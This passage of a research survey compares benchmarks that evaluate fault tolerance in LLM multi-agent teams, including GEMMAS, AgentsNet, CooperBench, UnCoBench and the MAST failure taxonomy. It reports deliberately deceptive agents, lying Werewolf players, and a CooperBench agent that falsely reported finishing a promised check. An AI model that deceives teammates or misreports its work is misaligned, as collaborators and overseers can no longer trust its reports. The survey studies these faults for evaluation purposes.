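The two scores of 67.2 differ in the second decimal. Five models are too few to show that better coordination goes with worse code. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the underlying model's ability matters most. They also call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score, but the same model leads on both in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf.

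The comparison of the four topologies covered only the research scenario. The graph did best, the star had a similar task score, and the tree had the lowest task score and used a lot of text. None of these runs included faults. A star and a graph can score about the same without faults but respond very differently to a crash, since a star loses its only planner if the agent at the center stops.

Werewolf comes closest to containing a fault, because the werewolves lie. In one game, the villagers became so suspicious that they turned against their own side. But lying is part of the rules, and the villagers know from the start that some players are liars. Measuring how much a liar harms a team would require running the same task with and without the liar, and Werewolf can't be played without werewolves. MultiAgentBench meets part of the sixth requirement, because Zhu and colleagues report how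 much text the teams used, but it meets none of the other five.

### Scoring the pattern of messages

*GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also measures what happens inside a team. It treats a run as a graph, with agents as points and an arrow wherever one agent could read another's output, and computes two numbers from it. The Information Diversity Score is the average difference between the texts of connected agents, so it is low when they repeat each other. The Unnecessary Path Ratio is supposed to be the share of communication paths that contribute nothing useful.

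They applied these measures to teams answering mathematics and other questions from five existing single-agent tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two systems with nearly the same accuracy (a 2.1% difference) differed by 12.8% in diversity and by 80% in unnecessary paths.

The second measure is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues' algorithm counts a path as necessary if at least half of the agents on it answered correctly. Two agents that both answer correctly therefore form a necessary path, even if the second only copied the first. The ratio is the share of paths on which most agents were wrong.

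The diversity score tends to fall when members agree, but majority voting can tolerate a faulty member only if several correct members give the same answer. A wrong answer that differs from the others can raise the score.

*GEMMAS* is also a partial exception among these benchmarks, because one of the team's four specialist agents is instructed to propose plausible but wrong solutions. After two rounds of messages, another agent combines the outputs into a final answer. This is a simple fault model, since it specifies which agent is faulty and what it does wrong. But the adversary is always on the team, so measuring how much harm it does would require matched runs with an honest agent in its place. Testing how many adversaries the team can tolerate would require adding a second and a third.

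*ForestBench* (2026) extends the graph approach by comparing the graph of a run with graphs of good reference runs. Its similarity score gives a weight of 0.4 to the agents' roles, 0.4 to the connections between them and 0.2 to the size of the graph. A team that loses an agent and reroutes its work to other agents would produce an unusual graph, so recovering from the failure could lower the team's score.

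### Problems from distributed computing

*AgentsNet* takes its tasks directly from the classical theory. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, give networks of agents five problems:

- **Coloring:** each agent joins a group, and no two neighbors may join the same one.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, and no coordinator is superfluous.
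- **Matching:** neighbors form pairs until no two unpaired neighbors are left.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent becomes the leader.
- **Consensus:** all agents announce the same value, 0 or 1.

An agent can exchange messages only with its neighbors. The main experiments use 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, from three families. Small-world networks combine tight clusters with short routes between any two agents, scale-free networks have a few heavily connected hubs, and geometric networks link agents that are close together on a plane.

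Agents communicate in synchronous rounds, with all messages sent at once. In each round, every agent reads what its neighbors sent in the previous round and writes a new message to each of them. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives its final answer. Leader election and consensus run for 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the largest number of links separating any two agents, so that information can cross the whole network. The other three problems run for four, five or six rounds, depending on network size.

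Take coloring with four agents in a ring. Each has two neighbors, and there are three groups to choose from. (The number of groups is always one more than the largest number of neighbors, which ensures that a solution exists.) A run could go like this:

1. All four agents propose Group 1.
2. Each sees that its neighbors have also proposed Group 1, so it switches to Group 2. They all switch at the same moment, so they clash again.
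3. One agent suggests that everyone pick a number, and that the agents choose their groups in the order of their numbers.
4. The agents exchange their numbers. This was the last round, so each has to give a final answer without hearing what the others have chosen.

Grötschla and colleagues saw both difficulties in practice. Agents told each other that their messages had crossed, and some teams settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In one run with eight agents, an agent began by announcing "PRIORITY: 42" and asking for its neighbors' numbers. The others inferred its strategy, but several later joined a different group from the one they had announced.

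The main score counts a task as solved only if the whole network has a valid solution. Partial scores would be misleading. If the four agents in the ring chose their groups at random, two-thirds of the neighboring pairs would be in different groups on average, but only 18 of the 81 possible outcomes are valid. GPT-4.1 mini had a partial score of 0.58 for coloring but solved 5% of the tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, solving 80% of the tasks, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70%. Both models date from early 2025. Larger networks were harder. Grötschla and colleagues tried only Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, and it solved almost nothing at that size.

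Consensus was the easiest problem, and several models solved 99% or 100% of the cases. The task is much easier than classical consensus. The agents do not start with values of their own, so there is no validity condition, and a team whose members always answer 0 gets a perfect score. Every agent must also answer after a fixed number of rounds, so the task doesn't test termination.

These experiments never deliberately make an agent fail. Grötschla and colleagues state that their version of consensus has no "faulty or Byzantine agents". If an agent writes a message in the wrong format, the program prompts it to try again, which removes one kind of naturally occurring fault.

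Still, agents sometimes behaved like faulty processes on their own. In one run, four agents who could all talk to each other had to choose coordinators, and three of them had worked out a correct plan. In the last round the fourth, Jeremy, wrongly claimed that the others had no links among themselves and proposed himself as the only coordinator. Two agents believed him. The third, Danielle, noticed that his claim contradicted what two other agents had said, so she kept to the original plan, in which she was not a coordinator. Jeremy therefore ended up as the only coordinator, and the links among the other three had no coordinator at either end.

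This was a Byzantine fault in the technical sense, though nothing suggests that Jeremy meant to deceive anyone. Four fully connected processes can tolerate one such fault under the right protocol, but they need rounds to compare what each has received, and Jeremy made his claim when none were left. The benchmark counts the run simply as unsolved. Grötschla and colleagues report more generally that agents tended to accept what their neighbors told them.

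*AgentsNet* does specify the timing assumptions and the pattern of links between agents, both of which a fault model needs. It also makes the problem harder until the team fails, as it should under the fourth requirement, but it does this by adding agents rather than faults.

### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to everyday work. Two agents add different features to the same program. Each works on its own copy and cannot see the other's files, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the changes fit together and all the tests pass.

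The benchmark has 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In one task, the first agent makes images editable and the second adds a backup function, and both have to change the code that converts images into a form for storage. Software engineers on the research team wrote a joint solution for every set of features, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the individual features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

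For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of the tasks, about half as many as a single agent. Across all five models, the success rate of pairs was 30% lower on average. These models came out in 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the comparison is useful because it separates the difficulty of the programming from the difficulty of working together.

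In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average, since the leading models solved only 25% of the full set.

#### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with no way to communicate. The success rate did not change by a statistically significant amount, although agents with the message tool spent up to 20% of their steps on it.

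Removing the tool resembles an omission fault that affects every message, except that the agents know about it from the start. The comparison therefore includes runs of the same tasks with and without a disturbance, which the other benchmarks in this section mostly lack. It also exposes a weakness in robustness scores. A pair that does just as well without messages could get a nearly perfect score for tolerating message loss simply because its messages helped it little.

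The messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but still failed because the agents had never discussed which parameter values to use.

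*CooperBench* can distinguish merge conflicts from changes that merge cleanly but rest on incompatible assumptions. A merge conflict produces an error message, whereas incompatible assumptions would cause a silent failure if no one ran the tests. A single success rate doesn't separate the two cases.

#### Why pairs failed

To find out what went wrong, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned the causes to three groups:

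| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent was told what its partner was doing but acted as if it weren't happening | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | Agents did not share information or answer questions | 26% |

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't verify it, because it couldn't see the other copy of the program. Like Jeremy's false claim, this fault is a wrong statement from a component that otherwise seems to be working. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should back up claims about their work with evidence, for example by pasting the relevant code into the message.

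These percentages describe only failed runs. They exclude runs in which an agent broke a promise and the pair succeeded anyway, so they can't be used to measure coverage. Measuring coverage would require counting broken promises in the successful runs as well, or causing them on purpose.

### Opponents and disruptions

Two other benchmarks make the task harder without introducing faults into any of the agents. *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tank game with seven stages. In the first two, a single agent has to reach a base, and in the second of these, other tanks move and shoot at random. Later stages have two, four or eight agents, which defend their own bases and attack those of other teams. In the last two stages, agents from rival teams can form temporary alliances and then turn on each other.

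From the third stage on, the score is one point for each hit on a tank and five for each hit on a base. In the 2024 results, the strongest commercial models did well in the single-agent stages but could still improve a lot in the multi-agent stages.

An opponent in a game is a poor substitute for a faulty teammate, because the agents know the opponent is working against them. The opponent may also be weak. Wang and colleagues run the rival teams on a small model, Yi-1.5-9B, so that every tested model faces the same opposition. In the first navigation stage, Yi-1.5-9B moved in the right direction 54% of the time, compared with 49% for random moves.

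*REALM-Bench* (2025) contains eleven planning scenarios in which unexpected events force the agents to change their plans. A scenario can be made harder by adding parallel tasks, making the tasks more interdependent, or making the disruptions more frequent and severe. Increasing the disruptions comes close to the requirement that faults should increase until the system breaks, but these disruptions happen in the world the agents are planning for. If a road closes, a delivery team needs a new route, though every member of the team may still be working perfectly. It would be a different test if a planner crashed halfway through or a message about the closure never arrived.

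The table compares the benchmarks on the points that matter most for fault tolerance.

| Benchmark | What is scored | Is topology varied? | Are faults injected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent tests such as HumanEval | Correct final answers | Only if the study of the team does so | No |
| Collab-Overcooked | Task success, progress, requests and responses | No, always two agents | No |
| MultiAgentBench | Task quality, milestones, communication and planning | Yes, but compared only in the research scenario | No, though some players lie in Werewolf |
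| GEMMAS | Accuracy, diversity of messages, unnecessary paths | Yes | In part: one agent always proposes wrong solutions |
| AgentsNet | Valid solutions for the whole network | Yes, three families and up to 100 agents | No |
| CooperBench | Whether merged code passes both sets of tests | No, mostly two agents | No, but one condition removes all messages |
| BattleAgentBench | Distance covered, successful attacks | Team sizes and alliances vary | No, but there are opponents |
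| REALM-Bench | Planning under constraints and disruptions | Not one of its three scales of difficulty | Disruptions to the environment only |

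## Does a good score without faults predict a good score with them?

The earlier benchmarks don't settle this question because they rarely run the same task with and without a fault. In 2026, several researchers argued that the earlier scores are also misleading about robustness. They said that a team can succeed by luck, so its final success rate doesn't show whether it is robust. They also said that a result can look finished even when a requirement has been lost, and that the evaluations were designed as if agents' colleagues answer correctly, completely and on time. These researchers were all presenting new tests, so their descriptions of older work need checking.

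### Robust or lucky

Jia and colleagues ask whether a system succeeds because it is robust or because of "a lucky retry". Suppose the coder in the invoice team gets the rounding rule wrong, the tester rejects the function, and the coder's next attempt works. The benchmark records a success whether the coder understood the objection or arrived at the right rule by chance.

One way to expose luck in a benchmark score is to repeat the runs, which requires no new tasks. Suppose two teams each solve 60% of their tasks, but team A always solves the same tasks while team B has a 60% chance on every task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tests single agents that use tools, scores the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. By this measure, team A scores 60% for any number of runs, while team B scores 36% for two runs and 13% for four.

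Researchers need a record of the run to find out how a team recovered. Jia and colleagues count how often a team reacted to an injected fault, how often it repaired the damage, and how often it then finished the task. They treat automatic retries as fault tolerance, which is reasonable because a retry that works half the time still gives some protection.

But they ran each task only once per condition, so luck affects their own robustness scores too. One of their systems, Camel, solved 37.8% of its online shopping tasks without faults when it used GPT-5. If every task had the same 37.8% chance of being solved in every run, even a harmless fault would produce a robustness score of about 0.38, because the team would solve only about 38% of the previously solved tasks on a second attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the score for a harmless fault would be higher. A second set of fault-free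 runs would have measured that score.

Jia and colleagues also cite only two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, for their claim that current evaluations rely on success rates or completed sub-goals. AgentBench tests single agents, and AgentBoard, as they acknowledge, already tracks sub-goals. They don't cite MultiAgentBench, AgentsNet or Collab-Overcooked, so they haven't shown that the claim applies to benchmarks made for teams. It does partly apply to them. MultiAgentBench's milestones measure more than final success, but a milestone counts the same whether a team reaches it on its first attempt or its third.

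### A finished result with a missing requirement

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that prepare a configuration file for installing software on a group of servers. One agent passes on the name of a verified software package. Another, working from different information, names a different package. The third combines their messages into a complete and valid file that passes every check but omits the verified package.

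A benchmark would catch this failure if it checked for the verified package, just as one test invoice with a negative quantity would expose the invoice team's faulty function. CooperBench's tests catch many lost requirements this way. This criticism therefore applies mainly to incomplete checks, which researchers can extend. It is stronger for requirements that no test of the finished function could check, such as an instruction not to show customer data to an outside service. To find a breach of that instruction, someone has to examine the messages and tool calls.

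Mazumder and colleagues go further and claim that a team can do well on every existing benchmark and still fail at all four behaviors they measure: keeping to a constraint under pressure from teammates, passing on critical information, resisting a false belief, and keeping private information out of a later task. They did not run their teams on the existing benchmarks, and they acknowledge that they report no correlation between their measures and task success.

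Mazumder and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compare how four models rank in their evaluation with how they rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. The rank correlation is 0.8 on three of the four behaviors and 0.4 on leakage of private information, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They write that capability rank "broadly predicts failure rates", although the order of the models changes from one behavior to another. With only four models, a random ranking would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so this is weak evidence either way.

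### The same task with an unreliable colleague

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this much more directly in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*. (They are a different group from Huang, Zhou and colleagues, who experimented with clumsy and malicious agents.) They argue that existing systems and evaluations largely assume perfect colleagues. Their benchmark, UnCoBench (Unreliable Colleagues Benchmark), has 1,000 groups of tasks. Each group contains one task with reliable colleagues and three versions of it in which one colleague is unreliable.

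The main agent has to answer a question about three candidates, which can be people, sites or suppliers. It gathers the facts from five to seven colleagues, each with private records. In each round it can question one or more of them, or wait. The model under test runs only the main agent, while the colleagues all run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731.

In one task, a committee is looking for a mine director. A candidate must be a chartered engineer with at least 12 years of underground experience and a mine manager's certificate, must have passed the background check of March 2026, and must be free to start by 1 August. Only Marcus Vance meets all five conditions. The main agent also has to add up his relocation grant of 45,000 Australian dollars and his allowance of 15,000, which it learns from two different colleagues. Its answer counts as correct only if both the decision and the total of 60,000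 are right. The four versions differ in what one colleague does at first:

- **Reliable:** The colleague gives the right facts, as do all the others.
- **Misaligned:** The colleague who keeps the background checks reports that Vance failed the check of April 2026. This is true, but the committee asked about March.
- **Incomplete:** The colleague who knows the candidates' experience reports that Vance has between 5 and 30 years of it, instead of 17.
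- **Missed:** The colleague does not reply to the first request.

The main agent can always get the right evidence by following up. In the misaligned and incomplete versions, it has to ask specifically for the correct context or the exact value.

#### How the program checks the tasks

A language model writes the scenarios, but a program fills in the facts and checks two properties of each task.

For a complete set of facts *x*, the program finds *E*(*x*), the set of candidates who meet every condition. If *E*(*x*) has one member, the answer is that candidate and the corresponding number. If it is empty, the answer is that nobody qualifies. The program rejects any task in which *E*(*x*) has more than one member, because the answer has to be unique.

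Each colleague who counts as necessary must also really be needed. The program hides the facts that one colleague *r* holds, leaves everyone else's unchanged, and tries every value that the hidden facts could have. It collects the different answers in a set *O*ᵣ. It also sets *a*ᵣ to 1 if any of these values would make more than one candidate eligible, and to 0 otherwise. The colleague is necessary if

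|*O*ᵣ| + *a*ᵣ > 1.

Suppose the program hides the background checks in the mining task. If Vance passed in March, the answer is to appoint him. If he failed, nobody qualifies, because the other two candidates fail other conditions. The set of possible answers, *O*ᵣ, therefore has two members, and the colleague who holds the background checks is necessary. The task also includes a community relations lead whose records don't affect any condition. Hiding those records leaves only one possible answer, so this colleague is not necessary.

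These checks prevent a team from scoring high merely because it never needed the missing message. For the faults, the program also checks that relying on the misaligned evidence changes the answer, and that the incomplete reply is true but not enough to determine the answer.

Finally, a separate language model receives all the records and must solve the task correctly in all three runs. Of 1,296 candidate tasks, 1,000 passed every stage, and this last test accounted for 282 of the 296 rejected. The filter ensures that the tasks are solvable, but it also makes them fairly easy for a strong model when the other agents are reliable.

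#### Results

Huang and colleagues tested thirteen models as the main agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of them.

| Main agent | Reliable | Misaligned | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 51.9 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
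| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 57.1 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 31.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score two points apart with reliable colleagues, but 45 points apart in the misaligned version, where one colleague first supplies evidence for the wrong context. Qwen3.8-27B solved 775 tasks with reliable colleagues but failed 702 of them in the misaligned version, which gives it a robustness score of 0.09.

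Whether a model's score without faults predicts its score with them depends on the fault. For a missed reply, it predicts well for twelve of the thirteen models, whose scores changed by at most 3.3 points. The exception is Muse-Glimmer-30B, which scored 99.1% without faults and fell 47 points when a reply was missed. The general pattern fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that missing messages caused no silent failures.

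Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between the score with reliable colleagues and the score with misaligned evidence is 0.71. Models that do badly with reliable colleagues also tend to do badly with an unreliable one. But among the eight models that scored above 96% with reliable colleagues, the correlation is −0.07, so the reliable score doesn't help in choosing between them.

Part of the reason is that these eight scores lie within 2.6 points of each other, and chance alone can move a score on 1,000 tasks by about a point. The reliable tasks are too easy to rank strong models. A harder test without faults might better predict how models perform with faults, and UnCoBench does not rule this out. But in UnCoBench, models with nearly perfect scores on a task scored anywhere from 35% to 91% on the same task with one misaligned reply.

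#### Asking again

In the run records for the misaligned version, Claude Opus 5 followed up to correct the evidence in 90.8% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 13.3%. Each rate is within about a percentage point of that model's accuracy, so the models seem to fail mainly because they don't question the reply, and less because they mishandle the corrected evidence.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent recovered the right fact. Claude Opus 5 answered 90.7% of the misaligned tasks correctly, but only 78.5% of its runs show it recovering the fact and then answering correctly. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures are 14.5% and 7.3%. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses, or the classification of the runs may have missed some recoveries. The gap supports the criticism that a lucky retry can pass for a recovery, because accuracy alone would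 count every correct answer as one.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues gave six of the models increasingly specific help after the fault. They told the main agent that one reply needed attention, then which one, then what was wrong with it, and finally what to do. In the misaligned version, four models came close to their reliable scores once given the full instruction, so they could repair the evidence but did not find the problem or choose the repair by themselves. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below their reliable scores even with the full instruction. In the missed version, Muse-Glimmer-30B regained most of its lost score once the help specified which request was still unanswered.

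A general warning helped much less. For four of the weaker models, adding "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the reliable version and in each single-fault version. Neither experiment included GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear whether a warning would help a stronger model that often fails to follow up.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how many rounds recovery takes. When a reply was missed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.97 rounds on average and Claude Opus 5 took 3.24. Deliberate waiting accounted for 1.46 of GPT-5.6 Sol's extra rounds.

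#### One coordinator and a second chance

In the main experiment, only one colleague failed. Huang et al. also tested five of the models with two and three failing colleagues. GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy fell from 96.2% with one missed reply to 86.6% with two and 70.3% with three, but with incomplete replies it rose slightly, from 87.8% to 89.6%.

When three colleagues each failed in a different way, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 45.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.6%. If the faults had acted independently, the models' single-fault results would imply about 66% and 35%. So even a score with one fault can be a poor predictor of the score with several at once.

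The faults in UnCoBench are also mild by classical standards. A colleague that misses one request but answers the next has an omission fault, which is much easier to tolerate than a crash. The misaligned colleague gives a wrong value but corrects it when the main agent asks the right question, whereas a Byzantine colleague could keep giving wrong values. Because the main agent can always find the right evidence somehow, UnCoBench doesn't test whether it can recognize that evidence is permanently unavailable and decline to answer.

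Finally, UnCoBench measures how well one model coordinates other agents that mostly answer its questions. No other agent reviews the main agent's answer, whereas the invoice team's tester might catch an error that the planner let through. A model's low score therefore does not imply that every team using the model would do as badly.

### How fair the charges are

The earlier benchmarks included some faulty colleagues. GEMMAS had a deliberately wrong agent, Werewolf had liars, agents in CooperBench broke promises, and an agent named Jeremy misled its neighbors in AgentsNet. But these benchmarks don't control their agents' errors, which occur at unknown rates, and a model that errs less also gives its teammates fewer errors to cope with. UnCoBench separates making fewer errors from coping with teammates' errors by giving every main agent the same kind of colleagues with the same planned faults.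 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers, including Jia and colleagues, already test teams with controlled faults.

The comparison tables in the later papers deserve more suspicion. Mazumder and colleagues compare multi-agent benchmarks in ten columns, and only AgentCollabBench has a tick in every column. But four of the columns are the behaviors that AgentCollabBench was designed around, so benchmarks with other aims were bound to lack some ticks. The table omits both MAS-FIRE and the faulty-agent experiments by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, which also impose faults on teams. It marks MultiAgentBench as varying topology and measuring behavior quantitatively, although Mazumder and colleagues elsewhere call that benchmark's coordination signals "qualitative".

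Gupta's comparison table likewise gives only ReliabilityBench a tick in every column, for repeated runs, rephrased tasks, injected faults and a range of domains. None of the six other benchmarks tests multi-agent systems, so the table is no evidence about benchmarks that do. The tick for repeated runs is also generous, since the experiments used two models and ran each setting twice.

The best defense of the earlier benchmarks is that they were designed to measure capability. Zhu and colleagues designed MultiAgentBench because single-agent tests overlook how agents interact, and its milestones and topologies serve that purpose. A test of cooperation can be sound even if none of the agents crashes. Fault-free scores are also needed as a baseline. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Mistral Small 4 score similarly on UnCoBench's misaligned tasks, at 14.5% and 16.9%. Comparing these results with their reliable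 scores shows that the fault lowered DeepSeek's score by 78 points and Mistral's by 40.

This defense fails when someone draws conclusions about robustness from fault-free scores. Zhu and colleagues do so in passing when they write that models with good task scores and decent coordination scores, such as GPT-4o mini, show "more robust and reliable performance across scenarios". If they mean that such models do consistently well in different kinds of tasks, their experiments can support the claim. But they injected no faults, so a developer can't learn from the results whether a team built on GPT-4o mini would still finish its task after losing an agent.

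## What do failure catalogues and attack benchmarks add?

Failure catalogues and attack benchmarks examine failure directly. The catalogues classify what went wrong in recorded runs, and related datasets test whether a failure can be traced to its source. The benchmarks measure how a team behaves when someone tries to subvert it. A catalogue can indicate how often a fault occurs, and an attack can expose a weakness that ordinary runs rarely reveal, but neither kind of evaluation measures fault tolerance in the classical sense.

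### How researchers built MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts started without a list of expected failures and read 150 run records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They gave each problem a short label, then compared and merged the labels until further records produced no new kinds of problem. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

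Next, three annotators went through three rounds of independently labeling five records, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators labeled only 15 records and had helped to revise the definitions they were applying, so other people might agree less. Human annotators later reached 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop MAST.

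OpenAI's o1, a language model, labeled all 1,642 runs in the full dataset, which covers seven systems. In a test against human experts, o1 matched 94% of their judgments, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Chance agreement was about 74% because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so annotators usually answer "absent". o1 missed 23% of the labels that the experts assigned, and 17% of the labels it assigned were ones the experts had not. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that language models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs.

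The latest version of MAST has fourteen failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%), repeating finished steps (15.7%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%) | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) | 32% |
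| Task verification | Stopping too early (6.2%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), checking incorrectly (9.1%) | 24% |

The shares add up to 100%, although one run can have several failure modes, so they appear to be shares of all labels. The figure of 15.7% therefore doesn't mean that agents repeated finished steps in 15.7% of runs. In the classical vocabulary, most of these "failure modes" are faults or errors rather than failures. For example, a coder that repeats a step has not yet caused the team to fail.

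Runs with more labels count for more in these shares, so the choice of models matters. o1 assigned about seven failure modes per run in 200 runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small and now very old model, and about two and a half per run in 200 runs of the same two systems with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Leaving out the CodeLlama runs could change the shares even if no team behaved differently.

Later papers sometimes quote the shares without this context. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives figures from an earlier version of MAST: 42%, 37% and 21% for the first, second and third groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a list of MAST percentages as the rates in its own runs, but at least seven match the published figures exactly, so the list probably comes from the original dataset.

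The catalogue is more informative when used to compare two systems under the same conditions. ChatDev and MetaGPT both imitate a software company, and Cemri and colleagues ran each on the same 100 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. ChatDev's agents didn't recognize when to stop in 94 runs and stopped too early in 1, while MetaGPT's didn't recognize when to stop in 3 runs and stopped too early in 47. A success rate would not have shown that the two systems have opposite problems, or that these problems depend on how the agents are organized as well as on the model.

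### Common problems and harmful ones

How often a problem appears in failed runs depends on how common it is in general as well as on how much harm it does, so the most frequent problem is not necessarily the best one to repair first.

Suppose the invoice team completes 1,000 runs. The coder repeats a finished step in 400 runs, invents a tax rate in another 100, and does neither in the remaining 500.

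| What the coder did | Runs | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a finished step | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Invented a tax rate | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Neither | 500 | 25 | 5% |

A catalogue of the 100 failed runs would list repetition first, at 40% of failures, and the invented tax rate second, at 35%. It would leave out the 360 runs that succeeded despite repetition and the 65 that succeeded despite an invented rate. Without those runs, nobody can calculate the failure rates in the last column.

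The last row shows that some runs fail without either problem. Even if repetition were harmless, about 5% of the 400 runs with repetition would fail, and the catalogue would still list repetition in those 20 runs. Repetition therefore accounts for about 20 extra failures, while the invented tax rate accounts for about 30. Preventing the invented tax rate would help more, even though repetition appears in more failed runs.

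*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of a single agent that investigates faults in computer systems. With Kimi-K2 as its model, the agent repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Repeating steps is often sensible in this work, for example to check whether a repaired service has become stable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that agents using Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

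MAST's dataset includes successful runs, so Cemri and colleagues could compare them with failed ones. They call two modes nearly "fatal": not recognizing when to stop, and withholding information. But the comparison uses very few runs. Their percentages are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. In each system, only two runs did not recognize when to stop and only one withheld information, and all of these runs failed. Because 20 of the 30 ChatDev runs failed, two runs chosen at random would both be failures 44% of the time. Sebin and colleagues had more runs but reached no clear conclusion about incorrect checking. They call it the strongest predictor of failure in one place and list it among the recoverable problems in another.

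A larger dataset alone would not settle the matter. If the coder invents tax rates mainly when a request is long and confusing, such requests may also fail more often for other reasons, and the 30 extra failures in the example would partly reflect the difficulty of the requests. Imposing the fault on randomly chosen runs removes this connection, and researchers who make an agent faulty on purpose try to do this. But they choose how many faults to impose, so their experiments can't measure how often the faults occur naturally.

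Cemri and colleagues came closer to testing causes by changing the teams and running them again. In one experiment they gave ChatDev clearer role instructions, and in another they let work go back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied. ChatDev originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It solved 11 (34.4%) with the first change and 13 (40.6%) with the second, which is encouraging, though some of the gain could be luck. In a second system, AG2 running GPT-4, better instructions raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new division of roles made no statistically significant difference. These experiments measure the benefit of a repair, which may affect several failure modes at once.

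### Which agent, and at which step?

MAST labels show which problems occurred in a run, but not which one made it fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the responsible agent and step, known as failure attribution, as a separate and rapidly growing field. The paper notes that long runs make manual attribution impractical, and that developers have little to guide their improvements without attribution.

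Who&When is a dataset of failed runs for testing this ability. Each run is annotated with the agent and the step responsible, and a method has to find both. AgenTracer is a model with about eight billion parameters, trained for this task. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), its training data came from counterfactual replay and fault injection. Counterfactual replay means correcting one step of a failed run and continuing from there to see whether the run now succeeds. In fault injection, the experimenter corrupts a step, so they know the right answer in advance.

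Sometimes more than one agent can reasonably be blamed for a failure. Suppose the planner omits negative quantities, the coder follows the plan, and the tester doesn't compare the function with the user's request. Correcting either the planner or the tester would prevent the failure. A rule such as "blame the earliest step whose correction would help" would select the planner, but a developer might prefer to improve the tester, which could also catch the coder's mistakes.

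The outcome of a replay also varies by chance, so the experimenter would have to replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it.

### Diagnosing injected faults

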